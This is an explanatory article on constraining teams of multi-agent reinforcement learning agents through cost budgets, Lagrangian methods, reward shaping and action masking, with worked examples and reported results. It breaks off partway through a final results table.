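# Constraining teams of learning agents with safe reinforcement learning, reward shaping and action masking

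## Teams that learn, and the places where a designer can limit them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents, such as warehouse robots, rescue drones or the units of one side in a video game, by trial and error in a shared environment. Designers usually want the team to respect certain limits as well as score highly. For example, robots should not collide, and drones should stay within a permitted altitude. A designer can impose a limit by setting a maximum level of harm that training must respect, by changing the reward, or by removing actions from the agents' options. Researchers disagree about whether these tools are enough for a team, since a team can avoid every forbidden act and still fail to settle who does what.

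### From one agent to several

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. Safe reinforcement learning adds explicit limits on harmful outcomes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines its goal as achieving high reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment,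 which is difficult because the agent learns from its mistakes.

A Markov game is the standard model of several agents acting in a shared state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares it symbol by symbol with a Markov decision process and finds only two changes. The single action becomes a joint action with one entry per agent, and each agent chooses its entry without seeing the others'. The single reward becomes a list of rewards, one per agent. If these rewards differ, there is in general no best behaviour for the group, only equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

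Many cooperative problems need a different model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), because the agents share one reward but each sees only part of the state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sets out a version in which every agent acts on its own history of actions and observations, and the team receives a single reward for the joint action. Partial observability is harder for a team member than for a lone agent. A lone agent can condense its history into a belief about the hidden state, but a team member must also guess what its teammates have seen, because their actions depend on it. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right with probability 0.8. If both simply follow their signals, they choose different doors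 32 per cent of the time. In the worst case, finding the best behaviour in a finite Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time, whereas solving an ordinary Markov decision process takes polynomial time.

A joint policy is the collection of all the agents' policies. Under independent policies (also called product policies), each agent draws its action separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities: π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s). A Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy without randomness, which independent policies can represent. Kushwaha and colleagues point out, however, that under cost limits the best policy may have to mix actions at random, and then it matters whether the agents can randomise together.

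Independence at deployment does not require independence in training. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark based on the game StarCraft II, describes the usual arrangement: in a simulator the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history, while each finished policy depends only on its own agent's history. This is centralised training with decentralised execution. Two of its best-known algorithms recur in the experiments on constrained teams:

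- MAPPO improves each agent's policy with the help of a critic, a value estimate that draws on centralised information during training.
- QMIX learns a value function for each agent and combines them so that the joint value never falls when an individual value rises, which lets each agent pick its own best action.

Amato notes that QMIX's way of combining values should fail when an agent's right choice depends on what the others choose at the same moment. Any division of labour among interchangeable agents involves such choices.

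### Two robots and two jobs

Two identical robots work in a depot. Each chooses "fetch" or "guard" at the same time, without communicating. The team gets a reward of 10 if the jobs differ and 0 if they match.

| | Robot B fetches | Robot B guards |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A fetches** | 0 | 10 |
| **Robot A guards** | 10 | 0 |

There are two equally good divisions of labour. If A fetches with probability p and B with probability q, the team earns 10[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] on average. When either robot decides by flipping a fair coin, this average is 5 whatever the other does. Both robots flipping fair coins is therefore an equilibrium, because neither can improve on it alone, although the pair could double its earnings. A dispatcher who flipped one coin for both and gave them opposite orders would earn 10 every time. Each robot would still fetch half the time, but no pair of independent policies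 can reproduce this pattern, since two separate fair coins send both robots to fetch in a quarter of cases.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) analyses this game with a payoff of 1 in place of 10, and calls it the XOR game. It first considers parameter sharing, the common practice of training one policy and copying it into every agent. If each copy chooses a given job with probability α, the expected payoff is 2α(1 − α), which never exceeds one half. The paper also proves that methods of the QMIX family cannot represent this payoff table. Separate policies can do better. The paper proves that they can reach a perfect division of labour through small improvements, because choosing jobs by coin flip is an unstable equilibrium, and a slight imbalance between the robots moves them away from it. Which robot ends up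 with which job depends on their initial policies.

Identical agents can also break the tie with shared randomness. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) had each agent draw a random number at every step and announce it to the others. The numbers ranked the agents, and the ranking influenced what each agent attended to. These agents succeeded every time in the two-agent game, while baselines without the random numbers stayed near 0.5. However, agents trained as a pair with three jobs to choose from did not coordinate when a third agent joined them.

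### Why a group is harder to constrain

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots that each choose between two jobs have 4 joint actions, while ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, in every state. That is too many for a designer to check for dangerous combinations or for a learning algorithm to try.

The other agents also keep changing. Garrido-Merchán shows that if everyone else's policy stays fixed, an agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can learn as usual. That condition fails when agents train simultaneously, because the results of an agent's past actions depended partly on policies that the others have since changed. He illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose among three actions. If they choose the same action, the reward is 10, 6 or 4 for the first, second or third action respectively.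 If one chooses the first and the other the second, the reward is −20, and every other mismatch gives 0. With a partner who is still exploring at random, the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Each agent therefore learns to prefer the cautious third action, and the pair ends up with a reward of 4 instead of 10. Estimates of harm have the same problem, since an action may look dangerous only because a teammate had not yet learned to keep clear.

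Finally, whether one agent's action is harmful may depend on what another agent does. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a simple example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. Whether it is safe for one agent to choose 1 therefore depends on the other's choice. The same problem arises in the depot if the owner adds a rule that it must never be left unguarded, because either robot may then go and fetch, but not both at once.

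### What a designer may require, and where

Some requirements forbid a bad state. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a minimum distance between vehicles and a torque limit on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the arm. Such requirements must hold at every step, and good behaviour elsewhere does not make up for a breach.

Other methods keep expected cost under a budget. The designer defines a cost c(s, a), separate from the reward, and requires that its expected total stay below a limit d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. The limit still allows some violations. If a collision costs 1 and the undiscounted budget is 0.1 per run, a policy that collides once every ten runs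 complies. Wachi and colleagues also point out that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so capping expected visits also caps that probability. This cap can be stricter than necessary, because a run with five visits counts five times.

A designer may also want a rule about sequences of events, such as "always avoid region X unless Y happens". The current state may not be enough to tell whether such a rule allows the next move, because that depends on whether Y has already happened. Designers usually write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when, and translate it into an automaton that tracks the relevant past. Adalat and colleagues work with rules for which any violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps. Once the designer adds the automaton's state to the environment's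 state, breaking such a rule means entering a bad state of the enlarged environment.

The kind of requirement does not fix the place where the designer imposes it. There are three candidates:

- **The optimisation.** The algorithm receives reward and cost as separate signals and searches for the best policy within the cost budget.
- **The reward.** The designer subtracts penalties or adds guidance, known as reward shaping, and leaves the learning algorithm as it was.
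- **The action set.** An action mask gives chosen actions zero probability in a given state; a shield is a mask or action corrector derived from a formal safety specification and a model of the environment.

The depot's owner could use any of these methods to try to keep the robots from leaving it unguarded. The robots learn from a penalty only after they have incurred it, and Kushwaha and colleagues caution in their survey that adding weighted costs to the reward does not guarantee compliance. A correct mask works from the first step of training, but someone must know in advance which actions to remove. The survey also reports that designers often use such external filters for requirements that must hold at every step, because learning alone handles them poorly.

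### Roles, missions and the questions in dispute

None of these requirements mentions a job. A role is a stable pattern of permitted or expected behaviour that an agent can take on within a team. A mission is a set of goals that agents holding a role are permitted or obliged to pursue. Role distribution is the assignment of roles to particular agents. In the depot, the two possible distributions are "A fetches and B guards" and "B fetches and A guards".

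The vocabulary comes from research on organisations of software agents. *MOS-2* (2015), a comparison of organisational models, describes the early model MOISE, in which a role is a set of constraints that an agent follows while playing it. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, combines a team's structure and its functioning in a single specification, MOISE+. According to Jensen's *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems* (2010), obligations and permissions link the two. An obligation requires whoever plays a given role to complete a given mission within a given time, and a permission allows them to do so.

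Roles can also emerge without anyone specifying them. In *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) call roles "implicit" when trained agents show specialised, complementary behaviour that recurs across episodes. They also distinguish role constraints from safety constraints. A ban on collisions applies to both robots and doesn't assign jobs, whereas requiring A to guard prevents it from fetching, even though fetching is harmless, in order to organise the team.

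Advocates of constrained optimisation think the designer should state how much harm is tolerable and let training find the best joint policy within that limit. Advocates of masks and shields would rather make forbidden actions impossible. Those who favour reward shaping leave the agents free to choose but change the rewards for their choices. Those who take an organisational view think a team needs written roles and missions, with masks and rewards used to hold agents to them.

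The views differ on three questions. Can a rule about the whole team be split into rules that each agent can follow alone? Can penalties coordinate agents that choose independently when two ways of dividing the work earn the same reward? Should a designer define the roles or let the agents learn them?

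## Setting a budget for harm: constrained optimisation for teams

Under constrained optimisation, the designer sets the cost budget but does not have to know in advance which manoeuvres are dangerous or how the agents should share the work. The designer leaves both to training.

One reason to set a budget for harm is that a designer who instead subtracts a penalty from the reward has to guess how heavily to weigh harm against success, and can easily guess wrong. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, trained simulated robot teams with several penalty weights. Teams trained with low weights often violated the safety constraints, while those trained with high weights neglected the task. Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, found that raising their collision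 penalty beyond a certain point made the robots no safer and stopped the rewards from converging.

A budget replaces the guess with a limit in units of the harm. Du and colleagues demonstrate this with two agents that steer around two obstacles. The agents took long, careful paths under a limit of 1 expected collision per agent, and shorter, riskier ones under a limit of 6. The limit also leaves the agents free to coordinate in ways the designer had not thought of.

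### A limit and its price

The underlying model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c and a limit d to an ordinary Markov decision process. For a team with a shared reward and a shared cost, the problem is:

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here aₜ is the joint action and π the joint policy. A joint policy that respects the limit is feasible.

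Most algorithms handle the limit by turning it into a price. They introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, and work with the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The policy is chosen to maximise L, and the multiplier λ to minimise it. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) explains why this recovers the original problem. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ pushes L towards minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return, so only a feasible policy can be the solution.

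In practice the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policies and estimate their average return and cost.
2. Adjust the policies to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.

Suppose a warehouse team may have 5 near-collisions per shift on average. The multiplier starts at 0 and η is 0.1.

| Round | Measured cost | Update | New λ |
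|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 + 0.1 × 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 2.0 + 0.1 × 10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.0 + 0.1 × 3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.3 + 0.1 × 0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.3 − 0.1 × 2 | 3.1 |

After round 3, each near-collision subtracts 3.3 from the robots' training reward. The penalty falls again in round 5 because the team now has fewer near-collisions than the budget allows. The designer chose only the budget of 5, and the penalty was adjusted automatically during training.

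For a single agent whose problem the algorithm can solve exactly, replacing the harm limit with a penalty weighted by a multiplier loses nothing. This property, called strong duality, can fail for teams with independent policies. Neural networks weaken the theory further because they make the problem non-convex, so *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) gives measured violation rates and claims no duality guarantee for its method. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, note that finding the global optimum is NP-hard. They prove only that their algorithm gets close to a stationary point, where small changes to the policies no longer help. In their design, each agent has its own limit and multiplier and exchanges them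 only with its neighbours, because a multiplier can reveal private information.

### Taking turns to learn

Gu and colleagues applied these ideas to teams with two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which later work still uses as baselines. MACPO extends constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a single-agent method that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. At each update, CPO considers only policies close to the current one, because predictions from existing data are unreliable further away. Of the nearby policies whose predicted cost stays within the limit, it picks the one with the highest predicted return.

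A team cannot simply run CPO once per agent. Just as two actions that are safe alone can be dangerous together, two policy changes that would each help can do damage when the agents make them at the same time. MACPO therefore updates the agents one after another:

1. It draws a random order of the agents.
2. The first agent improves its policy on the assumption that the others keep theirs.
3. The next agent improves its own policy, taking the first agent's new policy as given, and so on down the order.
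4. Each agent must stay close to its old policy and keep its predicted cost under its limit, less a margin for the changes that earlier agents have already made.

The order matters because each agent's contribution to the joint advantage is calculated with the preceding agents' choices already fixed. The joint advantage measures how much better a joint action is than the team's average behaviour, and it equals the sum of these contributions. If no agent makes a negative contribution, the team's return cannot fall. Gu and colleagues also prove that an agent can predict its own cost without knowing the others' new policies, as long as all the changes are small. They use these results to prove that the return never falls and every limit holds at every iteration.

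The theorem covers an idealised algorithm. The practical version replaces exact quantities with approximations and can exceed a cost limit. If it does, a recovery step then reduces cost without regard to reward. In this formulation, each agent's cost depends on the state and its own action. A teammate's action affects that cost only by changing later states.

MAPPO-Lagrangian solves the same problem with Lagrange multipliers and avoids MACPO's computationally intensive second-derivative calculations. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it takes less computing time on most of the challenging tasks but does not guarantee that hard limits hold.

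Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots in which each agent controls some of the joints. Both started from unsafe policies and soon brought the cost to zero or nearly zero, while three unconstrained algorithms kept violating the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. Neither earned more than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates agents in sequence, so staying safe meant less reward. The tests provide little evidence about how agents divide up jobs, however, because the robot's anatomy fixes each agent's role.

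### One budget for the team, or one each

In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) compared giving each agent its own limit with giving the team a shared one. With individual limits, every agent learns its own multiplier and estimates its own costs from local information. All agents share one multiplier and one joint cost estimate under a team limit. To keep the comparison fair, they divided the team's limit equally among the agents.

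Splitting the team's limit equally among agents rules out some joint policies that the team limit allows. If ten rovers share a limit of 20 collisions, each gets 2. A plan in which one rover has 5 collisions in a crowded spot and the others have none is within the team limit but exceeds that rover's limit of 2.

Limits also interfere with exploration. In the rover task, the team earns a reward only if several rovers observe the same point of interest at the same time, and receives it only at the end of a run. The rovers must stumble on such a meeting before they can learn from it, but moving towards one another risks collisions, which they can avoid by standing still. In two other tasks, a chase and a race to a landmark against an opponent, Aydeniz and colleagues found that agents with individual limits stayed still early in training to avoid collisions and went on to fail the task.

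The usual way to encourage exploration is to reward randomness in the agents' actions. Under a strict limit, however, random movement causes collisions, and the multipliers then grow without bound. Aydeniz and colleagues' method, E2C (entropic exploration for constrained MARL), instead rewards an agent for reaching observations it has rarely seen in the current episode. In the rover tasks, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO with roughly half the constraint cost. Team limits did better than individual ones as the number of rovers grew, including in the hardest version, where four of the ten rovers had to meet.

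The exploration bonus seems to matter more than the choice between individual and team limits. In the chase and the landmark race, E2C learned to act with individual limits and did about as well as it did with a team limit, so individual limits alone are not enough to stop a team from acting. In the conference version, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), the team limit did better in one of two tasks. A practical drawback of the team limit is that the joint cost estimate has to take in more information with every agent added.

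### When no harm is tolerable

With a budget of 5 near-collisions, the multiplier can fall once the team has fewer than 5. If the budget is 0, the measured cost can never be below it, so the multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. Zhang and colleagues identify this as the cause of unstable training when designers demand zero violations. The cost is multiplied by this number in the training signal, so the policy updates grow as the multiplier rises.

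Their algorithm, Def-MARL, uses the epigraph form, a standard device from optimisation. Let J(π) be the cost of doing the task, such as the remaining distance to the goals, so that a lower J is better. Let h(π) be the worst safety violation during a run, with a value of zero or less if the run is safe. The epigraph form adds a number z, a target for the task cost, and asks for the smallest z that some safe policy can meet:

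minimise z subject to min over π of max{h(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0

The larger of the two terms is the policy's score. A score of zero or less means that the policy is safe and also meets the target. Suppose a team has to pass through a narrow gap and has three options:

| Joint policy | Task cost J | Worst violation h | Score at z = 5 | Score at z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush through together | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
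| Take turns | 6 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay put | 9 | −0.5 | 4 | 3 |

When the target z is 5, the lowest score is 0.3, so no safe policy meets the target. When z is 6, taking turns scores exactly 0 and meets it. No smaller target works, so the method selects taking turns. Because z is subtracted, changing it does not magnify the training signal as a rising multiplier does.

During training, Def-MARL gives the policies many random values of z as an input and deducts the task cost from z as the agents incur it. After training, each agent finds the smallest z at which its own learned predictor predicts no violation. In theory, the agents should then share their values and all use the largest. Skipping this exchange made little difference in practice, so each agent can act alone.

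Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated tasks. The official MAPPO-Lagrangian code adjusts the multiplier so slowly that its starting value largely determines the penalty, so they tried starting values of 1 and 5 and a faster adjustment rate. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most conservative baselines and performed the tasks about as well as the unsafe ones, using the same settings on every task. In a corridor task with three goals, the baselines with low penalties left one agent behind and those with high penalties abandoned the goals, while Def-MARL covered all three.

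The agents came close to zero violations but did not reach it, because the learned predictors make mistakes. On the six particle tasks, which involve simple moving agents, between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of agents stayed safe for a whole run. A wider safety margin raised the figure to 100 per cent on one task but slightly worsened performance. Memory limits kept training to 16 agents at most, but policies trained with 8 agents kept 99.5 per cent of agents safe in a team of 512 at the same density.

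The most striking evidence for the constrained view comes from real drones. Three drones had to fly through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals, without being told which drone should take which goal. They learned to cross one at a time and succeeded from all 16 starting positions. A centralised planner that repeatedly optimised the flight paths never succeeded, and a decentralised version succeeded in 62.5 per cent of runs. In another task, two drones kept a moving target in view, each taking over when the target was on its side. The drones divided the work without assigned roles, but the safety limit alone did not produce this behaviour. In the corridor task, a team could have stayed within the limit by hovering safely at the entrance. The drones spread out because the designer had set them the objective of minimising the total distance from each goal to its nearest drone.

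*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents that act at irregular or very short intervals. Continuous-time methods train neural networks to satisfy an equation for the value function, which works poorly if the value jumps at the edge of the unsafe region. The epigraph form makes the value continuous. Wang and colleagues also calculate the best z during training, whereas Def-MARL trains on random values of z and searches for the right one later. This removes a source of noise and avoids a search at every step after deployment. On continuous-time versions of the particle and robot tasks, Wang and colleagues report more stable training and better performance than earlier safe methods.

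### Adding messages and adding agents

Some accidents happen because agents lack information about one another's intentions. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) keeps the Lagrangian but adds a shared blackboard. Each agent predicts from its own observations whether it will soon run into danger. If the predicted risk passes a threshold, the agent posts a summary of its state, a learned signal of its intention and a flag for how far it will yield. The other agents read the most relevant posts before they act.

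Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on a standard set of safety tasks with three random seeds. These are the averages for the tasks in which agents had to move fast without breaking a speed-related limit:

| Method | Best return within budget | Final cost | Peak cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co2PO | 1709 | 12.30 | 231 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1593 | 1.54 | 2 |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.94 | 79 |
| MAPPO (no limit) | 866 | 525.34 | 855 |

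Co2PO's best return within budget was about 7 per cent higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but its agents caused far more harm during training and still had the higher cost at the end. Patel and Truong accept the early violations in return for faster exploration, which is reasonable in a simulator but much less so for robots that learn on a factory floor. Their account of the navigation tasks is inconsistent. They list returns within budget of 13.00 for unconstrained HAPPO and 10.00 for Co2PO, yet also state that no method reached the budget. The design is still instructive, because a flag for giving way supplies information that the budget does not contain.

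Du and colleagues designed SS-MARL to handle changes in team size. It represents agents, obstacles and goals as a graph in which each agent gathers messages from nearby nodes, so the same network works for any number of agents. Each agent can also have several cost limits. If an update breaks more than one, the recovery step focuses on the worst breaches.

SS-MARL brought every agent to its goal in all 100 test runs with three agents, in 93 with six and in only 3 with nine. None of the other methods ever brought all nine agents to their goals, and the version of MACPO with shared parameters had more than five times SS-MARL's collision cost. Du and colleagues report that the nine-agent SS-MARL team still met its cost limit, so a team can stay within its budget and almost never complete its task.

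Training on a small team and then enlarging it worked better. Policies trained with three agents succeeded in more than 90 per cent of runs with 96 agents. Du and colleagues extended the test runs to 200 steps to allow for the longer distances, so the extra time may explain part of the contrast with the nine-agent result. They reported fewer than 5 collisions per agent in the larger teams, a looser bound than the limit of 1 used in training.

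Learning to stay within a budget also takes a lot of trial and error. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reduces how much the agents must interact with the real environment by training them inside a learned model of it. It sets the team's multiplier from costs measured in the real system, because a team could meet its limit in the model but exceed it in reality.

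### What a budget leaves open

In the two-robot depot, setting the budget for unguarded time to zero would stop both robots from fetching at the same time. But neither this budget nor the reward determines which robot should guard.

*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two delivery robots meeting at a narrow corridor, one with an urgent package and the other on its way to collect one. A collision limit requires one robot to wait but doesn't specify which, and in this example an equal penalty leaves both waiting. The paper's method, LiRA, keeps a single multiplier λ for the team and learns each agent's share of it, ρᵢ. The shares add up to 1, and agent i's penalty per unit of cost is N × λ × ρᵢ, where N is the number of agents. With two robots and λ = 3, equal shares give each robot a penalty of 3, while shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give penalties of 4.8 and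 1.2, so the robot with the larger share has more reason to give way.

Cao and colleagues prove that, in games with well-behaved convex objectives, changing the shares can move the team between equilibria that use exactly the same budget but differ in total reward. In four simulated tasks with 3 to 400 agents, learned shares raised total reward by up to 29 per cent over equal shares and over separate multipliers for each agent. In one task, three buildings shared a limit on electricity demand. LiRA gave larger shares to the two that were cooling too much, and they then cooled less and became more comfortable.

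*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) calculates how strongly each robot's action affected a violation and divides the cost in proportion, without changing the total. In the paper's example, three robots carry a heavy load towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward, but equal blame gives them conflicting corrections and they get stuck. Teams trained with SafeDiSTL completed load-carrying runs safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as teams trained with other constrained methods. The calculation requires a simulator that can trace how small changes in an action affect the rest of the run. Both methods assign responsibility for harm, but not roles within the team.

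A limit on average cost also doesn't control how the harm is spread over time. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that causes no harm in 90 runs out of 100 and has a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost of 10 is below a budget of 25, but one run in ten reaches four times the budget. They tested five standard single-agent algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

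Most of those policies broke the average limit too. CPO on one task was the clear case of a hidden danger, since its cost averaged 19 over all runs but 139 over the worst tenth. Stricter constraints did not solve the problem in a crowded navigation task, because the return collapsed before the worst runs became acceptable. On the two locomotion tasks where the worst baseline runs were most severe, several methods brought the worst runs within budget and kept the return high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether the policy can often produce runs that are both safe and successful. Where it can, a designer may prefer to limit the bad runs directly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this by capping the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold.

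For a team, the cost may be averaged over agents as well as over time. Patel and Truong follow the convention of their benchmark and average the cost across all agents at every step. If nine agents cause no harm and the tenth has a cost of 100 in every run, the team's average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25.

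## Removing actions: masks, shields and barrier functions

A cost budget permits some harm, and training determines where that harm falls. An action mask instead restricts individual actions. If the mask gives an action zero probability in a state, the agent cannot take it there, either during training or in use. This is true whatever the reward encourages and however poorly the agent estimates danger.

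Advocates of masks and shields regard this as the decisive advantage when a harm must never happen. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, object that cost limits ensure safety only statistically, over whole runs. A mask also leaves fewer actions to explore, and a designer can read the rule behind it.

### The masked softmax

A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Let z(s, a) be the score of action a in state s, and let ν(s, a) equal 1 if the action is allowed there and 0 if it is not. The masked softmax is:

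π(a | s) = ν(s, a) exp(z(s, a)) / Σⱼ ν(s, j) exp(z(s, j))

The function ν may express the physics of the task, a safety rule or the job that an agent holds.

Suppose a warehouse robot at a crossing can advance, wait or turn back, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the robot advances with probability 0.665. When another robot occupies the crossing, the mask removes "advance". The remaining exponentials sum to 3.72, so the robot waits with probability 0.731 or turns back with probability 0.269. Waiting is 2.72 times as likely as turning back with or without the mask.

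Policy gradient methods train a network by raising the scores of actions that turned out better than expected. The size of each change depends on the action probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that these updates remain correct when a mask alters the probabilities. In any state, a mask either leaves a score as it is or replaces it with a constant, in practice a large negative number. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is too, and the usual calculation gives its correct gradient. The update does not change the scores of masked actions.

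Some programs apply the mask when the agent chooses an action but not when they update the policy. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which presents a research environment for real-time strategy games, calls this naive masking because the update is calculated for the unmasked policy, although the masked policy chose the action. The table shows the update with and without the mask after the robot has waited and done better than expected, with the learning rate and the advantage both equal to 1.

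| | Advance | Wait | Turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Probability with mask | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Change in score, correct masking | 0 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Change in score, naive masking | −0.665 | +0.755 | −0.090 |

Naive masking sharply lowers the score of "advance", although the robot could not have advanced and learned nothing about what would have happened.

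### How training without masks suppresses useful actions

Without a mask, an agent has to learn which actions are useless, and this can make it avoid actions it will need later. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corridor that ends in a staircase. The agent must walk right until it reaches the staircase and then choose "descend", which does nothing anywhere else. At first all actions are equally likely. In the corridor, training raises the probability of "right" and lowers that of every other action, including "descend". Because one network with shared parameters scores the actions in every state, the probability of "descend" also falls at the staircase, where the agent has never been. When the agent finally gets there, it almost never chooses "descend".

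Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression. It does not require an explicit penalty, because a wasted turn is already worse than a useful one. Their theorem concerns a state s\* that the agent has not yet reached, and an action a that is valid there but was invalid everywhere the agent has been. After T updates, the probability of that action obeys the bound:

π_T(a | s\*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

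Here n is the number of actions and K_T is the total suppression so far. Each update adds this amount to the total:

κ = η φ(s\*) · E[π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)]

The learning rate is η, and φ(s) is the network's internal features in state s. A(s, a) measures how much worse the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The expectation is over the states the agent visits. An update therefore does more damage if the useless action is still common, if it is much worse than the alternatives, and if the network's features for the new state are similar to those for the old ones.

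With 43 actions, the initial probability is 0.023. A total suppression of 3 caps it at about 0.001, and 6 caps it at about 0.00006. The decay is exponential in K, but K may not grow steadily. The formula for κ contains the action's current probability in visited states, so each update adds less as the action becomes rarer. The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed, but a deep network changes them during training.

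An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting randomly, guarantees each action a probability of at least exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest possible reward, β is the bonus's weight and γ is the discount factor. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this minimum is exp(−10,000), which is too small to protect any action. A much larger β would raise the minimum, but the agent would then keep trying useless actions in every state.

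Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, usually with 5 to 8 valid at a time. The "descend" action works only when the player is on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on that floor. In agents trained without masks, the probability of descending when it was possible fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million. Agents trained with masks descended with a probability between 0.5 and 1. In a corridor task from MiniHack, another game environment, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without masks.

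Training without a mask mainly slowed learning. After a billion frames in Craftax, the best unmasked agent scored 43.9, not far below its masked counterpart's 45.6. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game, the same unmasked design scored slightly higher than the masked one, with 19.2 against 18.9. Both designs solved the corridor task, but the unmasked one needed 84 per cent of the training frames to reach a perfect score, while the masked one needed 63 per cent.

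All these agents played alone. If a team trains one policy for all its members, the policy might become less likely to choose an action that most of them can rarely use, such as unloading at a dock, even for the one member that needs it. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test this.

### When the masks are gone

An agent always trained with a mask may learn nothing about which actions are valid, because it never had to choose between valid and invalid ones. The masked Craftax agent's score dropped from 45.6 to −0.9 when it played without true masks. In the corridor task, the masked agent's score fell from 1.0 to 0.3.

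Zabounidis and colleagues traced the failure to the network's internal features. In masked agents, the features for states where an action was valid and for states where it was invalid had a correlation of about 0.8 to 1, so the network barely distinguished them. Their remedy, feasibility classification, adds a small output for each action to predict whether it is valid, and trains these outputs on the true masks. Mistakes that would change what the agent does are weighted more heavily, so training focuses on actions that the policy is likely to choose. After training, the predictions can replace the masks.

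These are the Craftax scores for the strongest of the three network designs:

| Training | Score with true masks | Score without true masks |
|---|---|---|
| No masks | does not use them | 43.9 |
| Masks only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
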